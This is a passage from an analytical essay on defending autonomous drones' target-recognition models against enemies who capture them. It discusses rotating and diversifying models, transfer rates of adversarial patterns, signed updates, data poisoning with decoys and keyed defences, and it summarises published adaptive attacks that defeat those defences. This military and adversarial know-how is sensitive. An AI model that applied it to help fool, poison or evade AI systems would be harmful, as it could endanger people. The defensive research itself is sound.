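The formula also gives a rough budget. Suppose a working countermeasure reduces the drones' hits by a quarter. At 110 launches a day, 3,850 drones fly during the 35 exposed days, so the effect is the same as wasting about 960 drones, or $4.8 million at $5,000 each. Moving from a 90-day to a 30-day schedule means making two extra models every 90 days, which saves money if each one costs less than about $2.4 million to train, test and deliver. A small detector trained on footage that the army has already labelled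 probably costs far less.

### Drones that miss the update

The calculation so far assumes that every drone changes models on the same day. In practice, a drone may spend weeks on a lorry or in a depot with the model the factory installed.

Suppose a factory issues a new model every 30 days and each drone flies between 10 and 70 days after leaving the factory. The first drone with a given model flies 10 days after the model is issued, and the last flies on day 100. The model is in service for 90 days, three times the interval between new models. If the enemy captures it on the tenth day of service and needs 45 days to exploit it, about a third of the drones with that model fly after the countermeasure is ready, assuming production and delays are spread evenly.

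Crews can avoid most of this by loading the model just before launch, as they already do with the route and map images for long-range flights. Depots could then store drones without a model. But the crew's tablet still has to receive the new model, and units that are short of drones, under fire or out of contact will sometimes fly with the old one.

A developer could prevent drones from flying with a model more than, say, 45 days old. That would enforce the replacement schedule but might ground a unit's drones when it most needed them. A warning on the crew's screen is probably better, since a drone with an exposed model can still hit targets.

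### When an attack survives the update

The formula also assumes that a countermeasure stops working when the model changes, but one that fooled the old version may well fool the new one. Attacks often transfer from one model to another, and two versions from the same developer have more in common than most pairs of models. For example, if a developer adds 50,000 new frames to a dataset of 5 million, 99% of the training data is unchanged.

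Faster rotation helps less when a countermeasure also works against later versions. Suppose again that a countermeasure prevents a quarter of the hits by the version the enemy studied, and that half of this effect carries over to every later version. On a 90-day schedule, the fleet loses 25% of its hits for 35 days and 12.5% for the other 55, an average of 17.4%. On a 30-day schedule, it loses 12.5% throughout. Faster rotation therefore reduces the average loss by about 5 points, compared with nearly 10 if nothing carried over and zero if the whole effect did.

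None of the vehicle tests with printed patterns used successive versions of one drone model, so the share of patterns that would carry over from one version to the next is unknown. The nearest laboratory evidence is discouraging. In Zhang and colleagues' test of shelved models, even models trained on separate parts of the data were almost as easy to fool as a captured one. Countermeasures on real vehicles may carry over less if they depend on fine details of one model, or more if they work by covering up the vehicle.

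Before releasing a new version, a developer can use the old weights to prepare white-box attacks, as a captor would, and measure how many also work on the new model. It can also print the most effective patterns and film them on real vehicles. If most of the attacks still work, the update won't help against a captor, however well the new model does on ordinary pictures. The developer can then add the successful patterns to the training data, retrain the model, and repeat the test.

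It could also make a bigger change by training from different starting weights or with another architecture. That should reduce the overlap, but the new model's behaviour would be harder to predict from the old one's, so testing would take longer.

### Testing each version

Under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, a developer who changes a system after its initial operational testing must test it again to make sure that critical safety features have not got worse. For software this includes regression testing, which means rerunning earlier tests on the new version to find anything that now fails.

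Regression testing is harder with a neural network than with ordinary code. A patch to ordinary code usually leaves most of the program unchanged, so testers can concentrate on the part that changed. Retraining can change every weight, so a model that has learned to recognise striped trucks may also have started to confuse ambulances with vans.

Testers can do part of their work quickly by running a replacement model on recorded pictures. If it makes no mistakes on 3,000 independent pictures of civilian vehicles, they can be 95% confident that its error rate on such pictures is below about 1 in 1,000. At 30 images a second, this test takes under two minutes, but finding 3,000 independent pictures that resemble what the drone will encounter next month takes much longer.

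Test flights are slower. To detect a fall in the hit rate from 75% to 65% by the usual statistical standards, a developer needs about 330 flights with each version. Few developers could afford that many on a test range every month, but at 110 launches a day, combat would provide enough flights for both versions in six days. An owner could therefore give the new model to half of its crews, compare the results and then decide whether to send it to the rest. This works for hit rates if someone films the strikes, but developers have to test whether a model attacks ambulances before any release.

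Long tests do not necessarily slow the release schedule. A team that needs 20 days to test a model can still release one every 30 days if it tests the next version while the current one is in use. The drawback is that each version is based on older footage. This overlap also doesn't speed up an urgent update, such as one needed after stripes suddenly appear on Russian trucks, so crews still have to wait the full 20 days.

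### Faulty and hostile updates

Every release can also make the whole fleet worse. Suppose that 2% of new versions have a serious fault that testing misses. The chance of at least one bad update in a year is then about 8% with four releases and about 22% with 12. Releasing to a few crews first limits the damage, as does keeping the previous version so crews can switch back quickly. The old version should be stored on the crew's tablet, because a captured drone carrying both versions would give the enemy two models.

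An enemy might also try to install its own model through the update system. Signed updates prevent that as long as the developer's private key stays safe. The drone should also check that an update's version number is newer than that of its current model. Otherwise the enemy could install an old model that has a genuine signature and that the enemy can already counter. If the developer wants to return to an old model, it can sign the same weights again under a new number.

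Training data are harder to protect, because the Russian army appears in most of them. It could park decoys where Ukrainian drones are sure to film them, hoping that tired labellers mark them as tanks. Or it could put the same conspicuous mark on real vehicles for several months, so that the model learns to identify the vehicles by it, and then paint over the mark before an offensive. Labelling standards and a varied validation set make such tricks harder. Ukraine's ministry also screens companies that apply to Avengers Labs and excludes those with Russian ties or under sanctions, which reduces the risk of insider sabotage.

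Delivering models more often gives the enemy more chances to steal them. If the enemy steals a new model 20 days before its first flight, c is −20, and even a 30-day schedule with E = 45 leaves 5 days of exposure. An owner that sends every new version to several hundred tablets near the front could lose some of the benefit of rotating models, unless it encrypts the files and gives crews the key only when they need it.

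### Copies keep working

Replacing a model does not stop the enemy from using a copy it has already captured. A detector that recognised trucks in May will still recognise most trucks in September, even if its original owner has since replaced it. If the enemy wants to use the model in its own drones, each new version it captures is an upgrade it did not have to develop. If it captures every version 10 days after release and needs 30 more days to adapt it, its drones will run each new version 40 days after release.

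The owner keeps its lead only if captures become rare or the captor fails to read some of the files. The captor then has an ageing model and needs its own labelled footage to improve it. The investor Deborah Fairlamb told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine's advantage comes from constantly updating its data. But updating protects the owner slowly, and an owner whose model is far ahead of the enemy's should not expect replacing it regularly to preserve the gap.

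### AI and the exploitation time

A captor can use AI tools to shorten E. Dmitry Kuzyakin, who claims to have opened the Hornet's computer, said in remarks carried by Vesti that his team used neural-network hacking algorithms, but he did not say how much time they saved. The claim about the algorithms is plausible because current AI models can read unfamiliar machine code and search it for flaws.

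Suppose the 45 days of exploitation time (E) consist of 20 to get into the computer, 10 to find a weakness in the model and 15 to put the countermeasure on real vehicles. If AI does the first two jobs in a tenth of the time, E falls to 2 + 1 + 15 = 18 days. Even without AI, the first job takes less time if the computer is unencrypted, like that of the Molniya described in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026). Painting several hundred trucks still takes people and time, though an army could shorten that job too by hanging printed sheets on them instead.

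The table gives the exposure in days for a model that the enemy captures on day 10.

| Time between models | E = 45 days | E = 18 days | E = 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 35 | 62 | 73 |
| 60 days | 5 | 32 | 43 |
| 30 days | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| 14 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the model monthly is comfortably fast enough when E is 45 days, barely adequate at 18, and too slow at 7. Replacing it fortnightly is fast enough in all three columns, but at E = 7 only because the enemy needs 10 days to capture the model. If the enemy captured it on the first day, the model would be exposed for about half of the fortnight.

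The owner can use AI as well, to label footage, look for weaknesses and run the tests on recorded pictures. The remaining work is mostly physical for both sides. The enemy has to repaint or cover its vehicles, while the owner has to get a file of a few megabytes to its crews. The owner has the advantage wherever its crews have a reliable connection and load the model at launch. If drones leave the factory with a fixed model and wait two months in a depot, the enemy has plenty of time to exploit it, even without AI.

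## Fielding different models across a fleet

Replacing a model protects only the drones that have not yet flown. An owner can also field several models at once, so that a captured drone contains only one of the models the enemy will face the next day.

The case for fielding different models comes from an older argument about software. When every computer runs the same program, one flaw lets an attacker into all of them, much as one disease can destroy a field of identical potato plants. Security specialists call this a monoculture, and in the early 2000s many of them made the argument about Microsoft Windows. It applies equally to neural networks. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) points out that if a seller gives every customer an identical copy, an attack that works on one works on the rest. In *Sitatapatra*, Shumailov, Gao and colleagues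 (2019) give the example of a security camera in a bank vault. A burglar cannot experiment with that camera, but can buy a cheap home camera that runs the same network and practise on it. Similarly, an army that recovers one drone can use it to practise attacks on a whole fleet that runs the same model.

### What makes two models different

Two models are usefully different if they fail on different images, so that a pattern that hides a truck from one seldom hides it from the other. Transfer success, t, measures this as the share of attacks prepared on the captured model that also work on another model in the fleet.

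Two model files can look different and still fail on exactly the same images. A network layer consists of many small units, and a developer can shuffle them, along with their connections, without changing any output. A layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders, and an attack on one version works on all of them. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of tools that disguise a network by inserting redundant parts, because the disguised versions still give similar outputs and attacks still transfer.

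Buying from several suppliers does not guarantee different models, because the suppliers may all start from the same publicly available neural network. Different types of weapon may also carry the same model. CSIS describes Ukrainian AI modules that fit small FPV drones, long-range drones and turrets on ground vehicles.

Even retraining a model from a new random start only partly protects it against attacks prepared on another copy. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, a Google network that identifies file types and helps Gmail send attachments to the right virus scanner. With the weights, they could fool it about 90% of the time by changing ten bytes of a file. Attacks prepared on a copy trained from a different random start succeeded 35% of the time.

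A developer therefore has to measure t by developing attacks against each model and trying them on the others. Five models require 20 such tests, because attacks may transfer well in one direction and badly in the other.

### The average across the fleet

Suppose that a fleet has K equally common models and the enemy has captured one. Its attack succeeds at rate w against drones with that model (the white-box success) and at rate t against the others. A drone chosen at random carries the captured model with probability 1/K, so the average success against the fleet is

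w/K + (1 − 1/K)t

With K = 5, w = 0.9 and t = 0.3, this is 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42. The formula also equals t + (w − t)/K. Adding models shrinks the second term, but the average never falls below t.

| Number of models | t = 5% | t = 30% | t = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 48% | 60% | 85% |
| 5 | 22% | 42% | 82% |
| 10 | 14% | 36% | 81% |
| Lower limit | 5% | 30% | 80% |

A developer gains almost nothing by fielding ten models with a transfer rate of 80%, and would do far better with two models that have a rate of 5%.

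Fielding different models also helps only if an attack works better on the captured model than on the others. In the simulated tests with printable roof decals, the patterns rarely worked, and they succeeded about as often on the detector the researchers knew as on the ones they didn't. Splitting a fleet among several detectors would therefore have made little difference.

### When the enemy captures several models

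If the enemy has captured m of the K models and can find one pattern that fools all of them at rate w, the average becomes

(m/K)w + (1 − m/K)t

With three of the five models captured, the 42% in the example rises to 66%. With all five captured it is 90%, the same as for a fleet with a single model.

If the enemy captures a drone about every nine days, as in the earlier example, and the fleet has five equally common models, the enemy will have three of the models after about 35 days on average and all five after a little over 100. Replacing the models regularly can retire them before the enemy has all five. But a thief who breaks into the developer's server may get all five at once.

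The calculation is also too optimistic because it keeps t at 30%. An enemy with several models can look for a pattern that fools all of them, and such a pattern is more likely to fool the next model too. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, finds that attacks prepared on several models work consistently better than attacks prepared on one against convolutional networks, the family that includes YOLOv5. The results vary more against transformers, a newer type of network.

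Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, measured how much capturing several models helps an attacker. They wanted to replace a leaked model repeatedly without collecting new photographs. They trained each version on the original data plus a different set of artificial images, which made it behave somewhat differently from the others. From 50 versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier, they picked eight that resisted attacks built using one another. Accuracy without an attack fell only slightly, from 92.1% for the original to an average of 91.4%.

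An attack prepared on one of the eight versions worked on another 19% of the time on average. An attack prepared on all seven earlier versions together worked on the eighth 75.2% of the time. On those figures, attacks on a fleet flying all eight at once would succeed on average about 29% of the time after one capture and nearly 90% after seven. A filter that recognised attacks prepared on earlier versions cut the 75.2% to 22.5%. But a drone would have to carry that filter, so a captor could test patterns against it too.

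An enemy may not need the other captures. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers who knew how Google had trained its network and had similar data. As these attackers trained more substitute networks, their success approached that of an attack using the real weights. An army that knows how a drone's developer trains its models, and has enough footage of the same vehicles, could try the same method.

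### Training models to fail differently

Sitatapatra gives each network a key, which is a condition that the values inside the network should satisfy. One key was 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6, where x is an internal value. During training, the network learns to satisfy the condition on ordinary pictures. If a later picture makes its values break the condition, the network raises an alarm. The key also sets random scaling factors that push each network towards a different solution.

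Shumailov and colleagues tested the method on MNIST handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, with mixed results. In one CIFAR-10 test, a subtle attack cut the captured network's accuracy to 7%, while a network with another key still got 61% of the altered pictures right. A stronger attack cut the second network's accuracy to 21%, not much better than the 15% for an ordinary network with a different random start. However, the alarm caught about 95% of the pictures altered by the stronger attack. The attackers had full access to one network but used standard attacks and did not try to avoid the alarm.

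Networks with different keys sometimes shared weaknesses. Attacks on a network with the key 2x² + 4x + 5 < 6 worked almost as well on one with 3x in place of 4x, but not the other way round. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a maker of mass-market cameras might train several dozen families of networks, similar to what some makers of pay-TV smartcards have done, because a separate key for every cheap device would be impractical.

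*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trains a group of networks together. It alters a picture of a ship, for example, until one network's internal values resemble those for a cat, then trains the other networks to label the altered picture a ship. Each network learns not to depend on the details that misled the others.

Among three small CIFAR-10 networks trained with a method for making them differ, only 3 to 6% of the attacks that fooled one network also fooled another, compared with 60 to 70% under an earlier method. Training took 10.5 hours instead of one, and accuracy without an attack fell from about 94% to 91%. The method was less reliable with five networks. In one such group, 79% of the attacks on the second network also fooled the fourth, so a fleet using that group would have had two models vulnerable to many of the same attacks.

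DVERGE also protects less well against attackers who know about it. In these tests, where the three networks voted together, attackers with ordinary substitutes reduced the group's accuracy to 51%, and attackers who trained their substitutes with DVERGE reduced it to 24%. A group of ordinary networks scored zero even against attackers with ordinary substitutes. A captor who took a drone carrying all three networks would have them all, so for a fleet it is better to put one on each drone.

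Altering a finished model takes fewer resources than training several. Zhang, Chen and colleagues propose VeilNN, which gives every device a different copy of the model by splitting, merging and inserting layers and slightly changing the weights. Attacks prepared on one copy worked on other copies 45.5% of the time, and the changes reduced accuracy by about 3%. But attackers who had the original model succeeded against the copies 80% of the time, so a developer who relies on this method has to protect the original especially well.

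Putting different image-cleaning software in front of one model seems to add little diversity. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested programs that try to remove an attack by blurring, compressing or redrawing the picture before it reaches a classifier. All the programs were tested with the same classifier, and attacks prepared on one program succeeded against the others 80.4% of the time on average.

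### Hardened models can resemble one another

Adversarial training, which makes a single model harder to fool, can make a set of models more alike. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, hardened 36 types of network and tested how well attacks transferred between a selection of them. Hardened networks averaged 48% accuracy against attacks prepared on ordinary networks, but only 13% against attacks prepared on other hardened networks. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) similarly reports that a constraint that made each network in a group more robust also made attacks transfer more easily between them. It proposes LOTOS, a training method that reduces this transfer.

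The 13% probably overstates the danger because Awad and colleagues let attacks change each pixel value by up to 16 steps out of 255. Wang and colleagues warn that changes this large can spoil a picture for any model, even if the models share no particular weakness. With changes a quarter as large, Djilani and colleagues found that attacks from hardened substitutes fooled a hardened Swin-L only 8% of the time. A developer can combine hardening with diversity, but should test hardened models against attacks from one another as well as from ordinary models.

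Using very different architectures sometimes works better. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) describes physical tests of how well attacks transferred between eight models of varied design. The transfer rate was only 0.6% for one pair, but no model was completely immune to attacks made for the others.

Changing the architecture is less dependable protection for object detectors. The printed patches in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) transferred between YOLO versions, and also between YOLO and Faster R-CNN. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), patches designed for Faster R-CNN lowered detectors' confidence by 52.4% on average. One of these patches reduced confidence in detecting a potted plant by 42% on Faster R-CNN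 and by 100% on YOLOv11.

### Ukraine's many models

Ukraine already flies many different models, but it does so to improve accuracy. Breaking Defense reports that developers often retrain models for one sector of the front and one type of drone. When the article appeared, both sides were dug in around Bakhmut, while elsewhere Russian infantry were crossing open ground in small squads. A reconnaissance drone films its targets from higher up and further away than an FPV drone does, and the type of camera also matters.

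These differences may well make the models fail on different images. But most of the guidance software started from free public models, and the government has been gathering its labelled footage into one dataset. The VeilNN results suggest that models with a common origin may still fail on the same images, though Ukrainian developers change their models much more by retraining them on combat footage than VeilNN changes its copies.

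No one appears to have published field measurements of whether Ukrainian models fail in the same ways. Woo and Lee call attacks on overhead detection relatively underexplored even in research. Ukraine's defence ministry could measure this fairly easily, because developers train their models on its computers and it already has a validation set. It could attack each model in turn and count how many of the others miss the same vehicles.

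Tailoring by sector is also a poor way to spread the risk, even if the models fail differently. Suppose each of five sectors has its own model, with w = 90% and t = 30%. The average across the front is still 42%, but the attack succeeds 90% of the time in the sector where the enemy captured the drone, which is where its soldiers are most likely to use what they learned. If every unit flew a mixture of all five models, the rate would be about 42% everywhere.

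### The cost of variety

Each additional model needs its own tests. At the earlier figure of about 330 flights per version, comparing five new models with the five they replace takes 3,300 flights, or 30 days of launches at the Hornet's summer rate. An owner who replaced models monthly would finish testing one set just as the next was due.

More models also mean more chances of a serious fault. With the 2% fault rate assumed earlier, releasing five models a month instead of one raises the chance of at least one bad release in a year from 22% to 70%. Each fault affects only a fifth of the drones, so the expected number of faulty drones is the same. But commanders would face accident investigations more often, and investigators would have to work out which model caused each accident.

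Crews would find a mixed fleet harder to predict. A pilot learns from experience how far away the software can lock on to a truck, which helps less if the next drone in the crate behaves differently. Kateryna Bondar told Breaking Defense that Ukrainian soldiers already cope with what they call a "zoo" of technologies, with as many as ten software systems on one soldier's tablet. Loading a randomly chosen model before each launch would mix the fleet well, but a captured tablet might then contain all the models. Giving each crew two of the five models would be a reasonable compromise.

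The benefit of adding another model falls quickly as the number of models grows. Suppose a countermeasure prevents a quarter of the hits by drones with the captured model, and half of that effect transfers to the other models, so that it prevents an eighth of the hits by drones with those. If one model is captured and the fleet launches 3,300 drones a month at $5,000 each, the extra models are worth the following amounts.

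| Number of models | Average loss of hits | Monthly value of the last model added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | – |
| 2 | 18.8% | $1.03 million |
| 3 | 16.7% | $344,000 |
| 4 | 15.6% | $172,000 |
| 5 | 15.0% | $103,000 |

A second model that fails differently therefore justifies a good deal of testing, and a third may too. A fifth would be worth adding only if it were very cheap, and the money might be better spent on lowering t between the first two.

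A mixed fleet can also help its owner notice a capture. If crews assign the models at random, and drones with one model start missing trucks that drones with another still hit, the weather and Russian air defences are unlikely to be the reason. At the Hornet's launch rate, a few days of filmed strikes would be enough to detect a 10-point gap in hit rates.

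## Defences that rest on a small secret key

An owner who fields several models has to train and test every one of them. It would be cheaper to use one public design and vary only a short secret value inside it, as the users of a cipher do. Since 2018 several research groups have tried to build image classifiers that work this way. The key sets a hidden transformation, usually of the picture before it reaches the network, so the classifier computes

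y = f(t(x, K); w)

where t is the transformation, K is the key, and the other symbols mean what they did before. The attacker may know f and t, and in the boldest designs the weights w as well. But to prepare an adversarial example, the attacker has to work out how each pixel of the original picture affects the output, and that depends on K.

The network behind the transformation usually has no adversarial training, so nearly all the protection comes from the attacker not knowing the key.

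### The first keyed classifiers

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, used the simplest transformation. They rearranged all 784 pixels of each small picture in the same secret order and trained a network on the scrambled pictures. The network can still learn because the order never changes. They tested it on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. Under the same attacks, an unprotected network misread 92 to 100% of the digits and the keyed network misread 9 to 18%. On clothing pictures that had not been attacked, scrambling raised the error rate from about 8% to 11%.

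The attacker in these tests knew the architecture and the training data and could see the system's answer for any picture, but could not look inside it. The defence depends on that restriction because, as Taran and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who saw the scrambled picture that the transformation produces could easily discover the key.

Scrambling a whole picture also destroys the local detail that networks rely on. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it raised the error rate from 21% to 47%. Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2019) therefore tried a gentler transformation in *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification*. They wrote each picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine, and used the key to choose which waves in one part of that range to turn upside down. They then added up the scores of 15 networks, each with its own key. The error rate was 19% on unaltered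 photographs and 21 to 23% under attack. But a drone would have to run 15 networks instead of one, and anyone who captured it would find all 15 keys together.

In *The Taboo Trap* (2019, first version 2018), Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues put the key inside the network. During training, they penalised the network whenever its internal values exceeded certain thresholds. The choice of thresholds and layers acts as the key. Ordinary pictures then stay below the thresholds, while an altered picture often exceeds one and sets off an alarm. Sitatapatra uses a similar alarm.

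The simplest version of the Taboo Trap requires almost no extra computing, which would suit a cheap drone. On a CIFAR-10 network that was 94% accurate, it caught 92% of the successful attacks that made one large change to the picture. When the change was a fifth as large, it caught 1%. It caught only 5% of the successful attacks by DeepFool, which searches step by step for a very small change that fools the network. These were standard attacks, not designed to avoid the alarm. Shumailov and colleagues concede that careful attackers can break the trap, and recommend it for rejecting attacks on small devices that take little computing to produce.

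An alarm is less useful on a weapon than on a bank's security camera, which can alert a guard. A drone three seconds from a truck can hand control to a pilot if it still has a radio link. Without one, it has to ignore the alarm or break off the attack, and the person who painted the truck wanted it to break off. The false-alarm rate was below 1%, but at 30 images a second, a 1% rate would produce a false alarm about every three seconds.

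### Shuffling pixels in a block

*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) describes a defence that divides a picture into small blocks and scrambles only within each block, which keeps more of the picture's structure.

A two-by-two block of grey pixels might have brightness values 50, 60, 200 and 210. If the key gives the order 2, 4, 1, 3, the old second pixel comes first, the old fourth comes second, and so on, so the shuffled block is 60, 210, 50, 200. The same order applies to every block in every picture.

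Suppose one small part of the network adds the first and third shuffled values and subtracts the second and fourth. An attacker wants to lower the result by changing each pixel by at most 8.

- With the key, the attacker knows that the old first and second pixels count positively. Lowering those two and raising the others reduces the result by 32.
- Without the key, the attacker might assume that the order has not changed, lower the old first and third pixels, and raise the second and fourth. After shuffling, the changes are +8, +8, −8 and −8, and the result changes by 8 − 8 − 8 + 8 = 0.

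The second attacker knows the exact weights but still achieves nothing. With four pixels, this attacker could try all 24 possible orders, but a colour block of four by four pixels has 48 values and about 10⁶¹ possible orders.

AprilPyone and Kiya also tried inverting the brightness of half the values in each block, and replacing half of them with encrypted values from a lookup table. The encrypted version did best under attack. On ImageNet it was 72.2% accurate on unaltered pictures and 71.4% accurate under a standard white-box attack in which the attacker had the weights but not the key. An unprotected network was 73.7% accurate on unaltered pictures and failed completely under attack. If this result had held up, losing the weights to an enemy would have done a developer almost no harm, as long as the key stayed secret.

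### Larger models in 2023

Training a new network for every key is slow, so later designs start from a public model. MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, retrained only the first and last layers of a network on shuffled pictures. This took one pass through the training data for each key, but accuracy on unattacked pictures fell from 80% to 72%.

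The same three researchers, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, got better results in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) by retraining the whole of a larger network. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 85.1% to 83.4%. They proposed giving each device its own key, so that someone who takes apart one phone or car cannot use what they find to attack the others.

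The table compares the designs that try to classify altered pictures correctly. None of the attackers had the key.

| Design | Pictures | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | What the attacker had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture scrambled, 2018 | Fashion-MNIST | 89% | 73–88% | Architecture, training data, outputs |
| Fifteen keyed networks, 2019 | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 77–79% | Architecture, training data |
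| Blocks with encrypted values, 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 91% | Method, weights |
| Blocks with encrypted values, 2020 | ImageNet | 72% | 71% | Method, weights |
| Secret first and last layers, 2023 | ImageNet | 72% | 65–71% | Method, training data, the other layers' weights |
| Whole network retrained, 2023 | ImageNet | 83% | 79–81% | Method, training data, public starting model |

All of these tests altered digital pictures that each showed one main object. A truck 1 km from a drone may be only 6 to 18 pixels long, and scrambling blocks of four by four pixels could easily make a target that small unrecognisable.

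Block shuffling also does little against crude camouflage. If all the values in a block are the same, shuffling them doesn't change the block, so a plain grey panel gives the network the same input whatever the key.

### Attacks that work without the key

In 2022 a team at the AI company DeepMind defeated the block-shuffling defence completely without finding its key. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, devised an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for a particular defence. The attacker has the weights and the training pictures, and proceeds as follows:

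1. Freeze the captured weights.
2. Put a new, trainable function in front of them, in place of the secret transformation.
3. Show it ordinary pictures with their correct labels, and adjust only the new function until the frozen network gives the right answers.
4. Use the new function and the frozen weights together to calculate altered pictures, then show these to the real classifier.

The new function only has to turn pictures into a form that the captured network can classify, even if it doesn't reproduce the secret shuffle. Pictures altered to fool the function and network together also fool the real system. On CIFAR-10, the attack cut the accuracy of a classifier protected by block shuffling from 97% to zero.

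Rusu and colleagues also proposed their own keyed defence, which fits a tiny neural network to each picture and passes some of that network's internal values to the classifier. The same attack reduced accuracy from 93% to 35%. They say the design hinders attacks but do not claim it is robust. It is also slow, because transforming one picture of 32 by 32 pixels takes as much computing as running a large classifier.

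The experiment also suggests that a key is weak protection against copying. With the attacker's substitute in place of the real key, the captured network classified 95% of ordinary pictures correctly, slightly more than with the real key. The attacker had the full training set, which a drone does not carry. But an army that wanted to use a captured truck detector could photograph and label trucks of its own, though how many pictures it would need is unknown.

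The 2023 papers deal with this attack mainly by assuming an attacker who knows less. The paper on secret first and last layers acknowledges that adaptive attacks can bypass the 2020 design, and keeps those layers' weights secret as well as the key. In the tested network, those layers contain nearly 900,000 learned numbers, so the secret is no longer small. The paper on whole-network retraining tests an attacker who has the public starting model but not the final weights. This corresponds to an enemy who has not yet captured a drone, or has captured one with a different key.

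### Random choices and newer alarms

Some later designs add randomness. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) reports that a fixed group of four keyed networks was 1.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, while a group that made random selections was 76.5% accurate. The keys alone therefore provided almost no protection in that test. The 76.5% figure may be too optimistic, because attackers can often overcome randomness by averaging over many runs. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) reports that robustness fell to 0.26, presumably a percentage, when all four keys leaked.

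*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026), from the Japanese company Fujitsu, describes the most recent keyed alarm. The detector rounds each pixel value to a neighbouring prime number, and a secret bit for each pixel decides whether to round up or down. For example, a brightness of 38 on a scale of 100 becomes 37 or 41. The detector then compares how the picture relates to known pictures twice, once using the rounded pixels and once using the network's internal values. An attack usually disturbs the second comparison more than the first.

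The detector distinguished altered pictures from clean ones with over 95% accuracy for 12 of 13 kinds of attack. Its accuracy fell to 84–90% against attackers who knew the design but not the secret bits and tried to keep the two comparisons consistent. That is still a good result, but other researchers have had little time to attack the design, and the 2020 defence also did well in its inventors' own adaptive tests. Kaul and colleagues recommend the detector where assurance matters more than speed, so it is poorly suited to the last seconds of a drone's flight.

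### How these keys differ from a cipher's

**These defences have no proof of security comparable to those in cryptography.** Cryptographers can often show that breaking a system would require solving a problem that experts have failed to solve for decades. Rusu and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that a classifier's robustness could rest on such a problem, but they called building such a classifier for images an open question. The theorems behind Fujitsu's detector depend instead on assumptions about how pictures and the network's internal values are distributed.

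Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove more generally, in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, that every learnable classification task has either a defence or an attack that fools all defenders with much less computing power than the attacker. In the defence, the defender publishes the model and keeps secret a string that the alarm uses, much like a key. But the guarantee covers only attackers whose computing power is below roughly the square root of the defender's. Ignoring constants, a defender who used 10¹⁸ steps would be safe from attackers who used fewer than about 10⁹. A cipher instead favours its owner, who encrypts in a fraction of a second while the enemy faces 10³⁸ guesses. The theorem also doesn't establish whether truck recognition has such a defence or such an attack.

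**A nearly correct key is useful to an attacker.** AprilPyone and Kiya inverted half the 48 values in each block, which allows about 3 × 10¹³ patterns. They then searched for the pattern as an attacker with the weights would, starting from a random guess, swapping two entries at a time, and keeping any swap that improved the network's accuracy on 128 pictures. Ten rounds take only about 11,000 trials, yet attacks prepared with the resulting pattern succeeded 78% of the time. Against shuffling and encrypted values, attacks prepared the same way succeeded less than 4% of the time. With a good cipher, a key that is wrong in one place gives gibberish, so an attacker can't find the key by improving a guess step by step.

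Keys can also differ in strength. With three different keys, each a choice of threshold and layer, the Taboo Trap detected 94%, 92% and 61% of the pictures from one kind of attack. A developer would have to test each key before using it, which is not necessary with a cipher key.

**A new key usually requires a new model.** The network is trained on pictures scrambled in one particular way, so AprilPyone and Kiya replace the key by retraining it. In the better of the 2023 designs, retraining took about 15 hours on four Nvidia A100 data-centre processors. Changing the key in Fujitsu's detector should take less computing. Its classifier does not receive the rounded pixels, so a developer would probably only have to process the reference pictures again and refit a small final step.

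Measured against the two conditions for a legitimate secret, most of these keys are neither easy to replace nor safe from extraction.

### When the enemy has the whole drone

These designs all depend on the attacker not having the key. An autonomous drone has to apply the transformation in flight, so the key is on board along with the weights. An enemy who reads both can calculate attacks as easily as against an ordinary network.

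Research on hidden triggers in models faces a similar problem. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) notes that a self-contained model has to get its key from either its input or its weights. If the key is in the input, anyone who can see the input can read the key. A drone's camera picture contains no key, so the drone has to store one.

The crew could supply the key at launch, and the drone could lose it when the power goes off. A captor would then have the weights but not the key. Under those conditions, Rusu and colleagues reduced the accuracy of networks defended by block shuffling to zero. An owner who can keep a secret off a captured drone would do better to encrypt the weights with it. Without the key, the captor would then have no readable network to put a substitute in front of.

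A captured computer that is locked but still running poses a different problem, because it applies the correct key to any picture the captor feeds into it. AprilPyone and Kiya explicitly exclude attackers who can see the model's outputs under the correct key, so their results provide little evidence about this case.

### A separate key for each weapon

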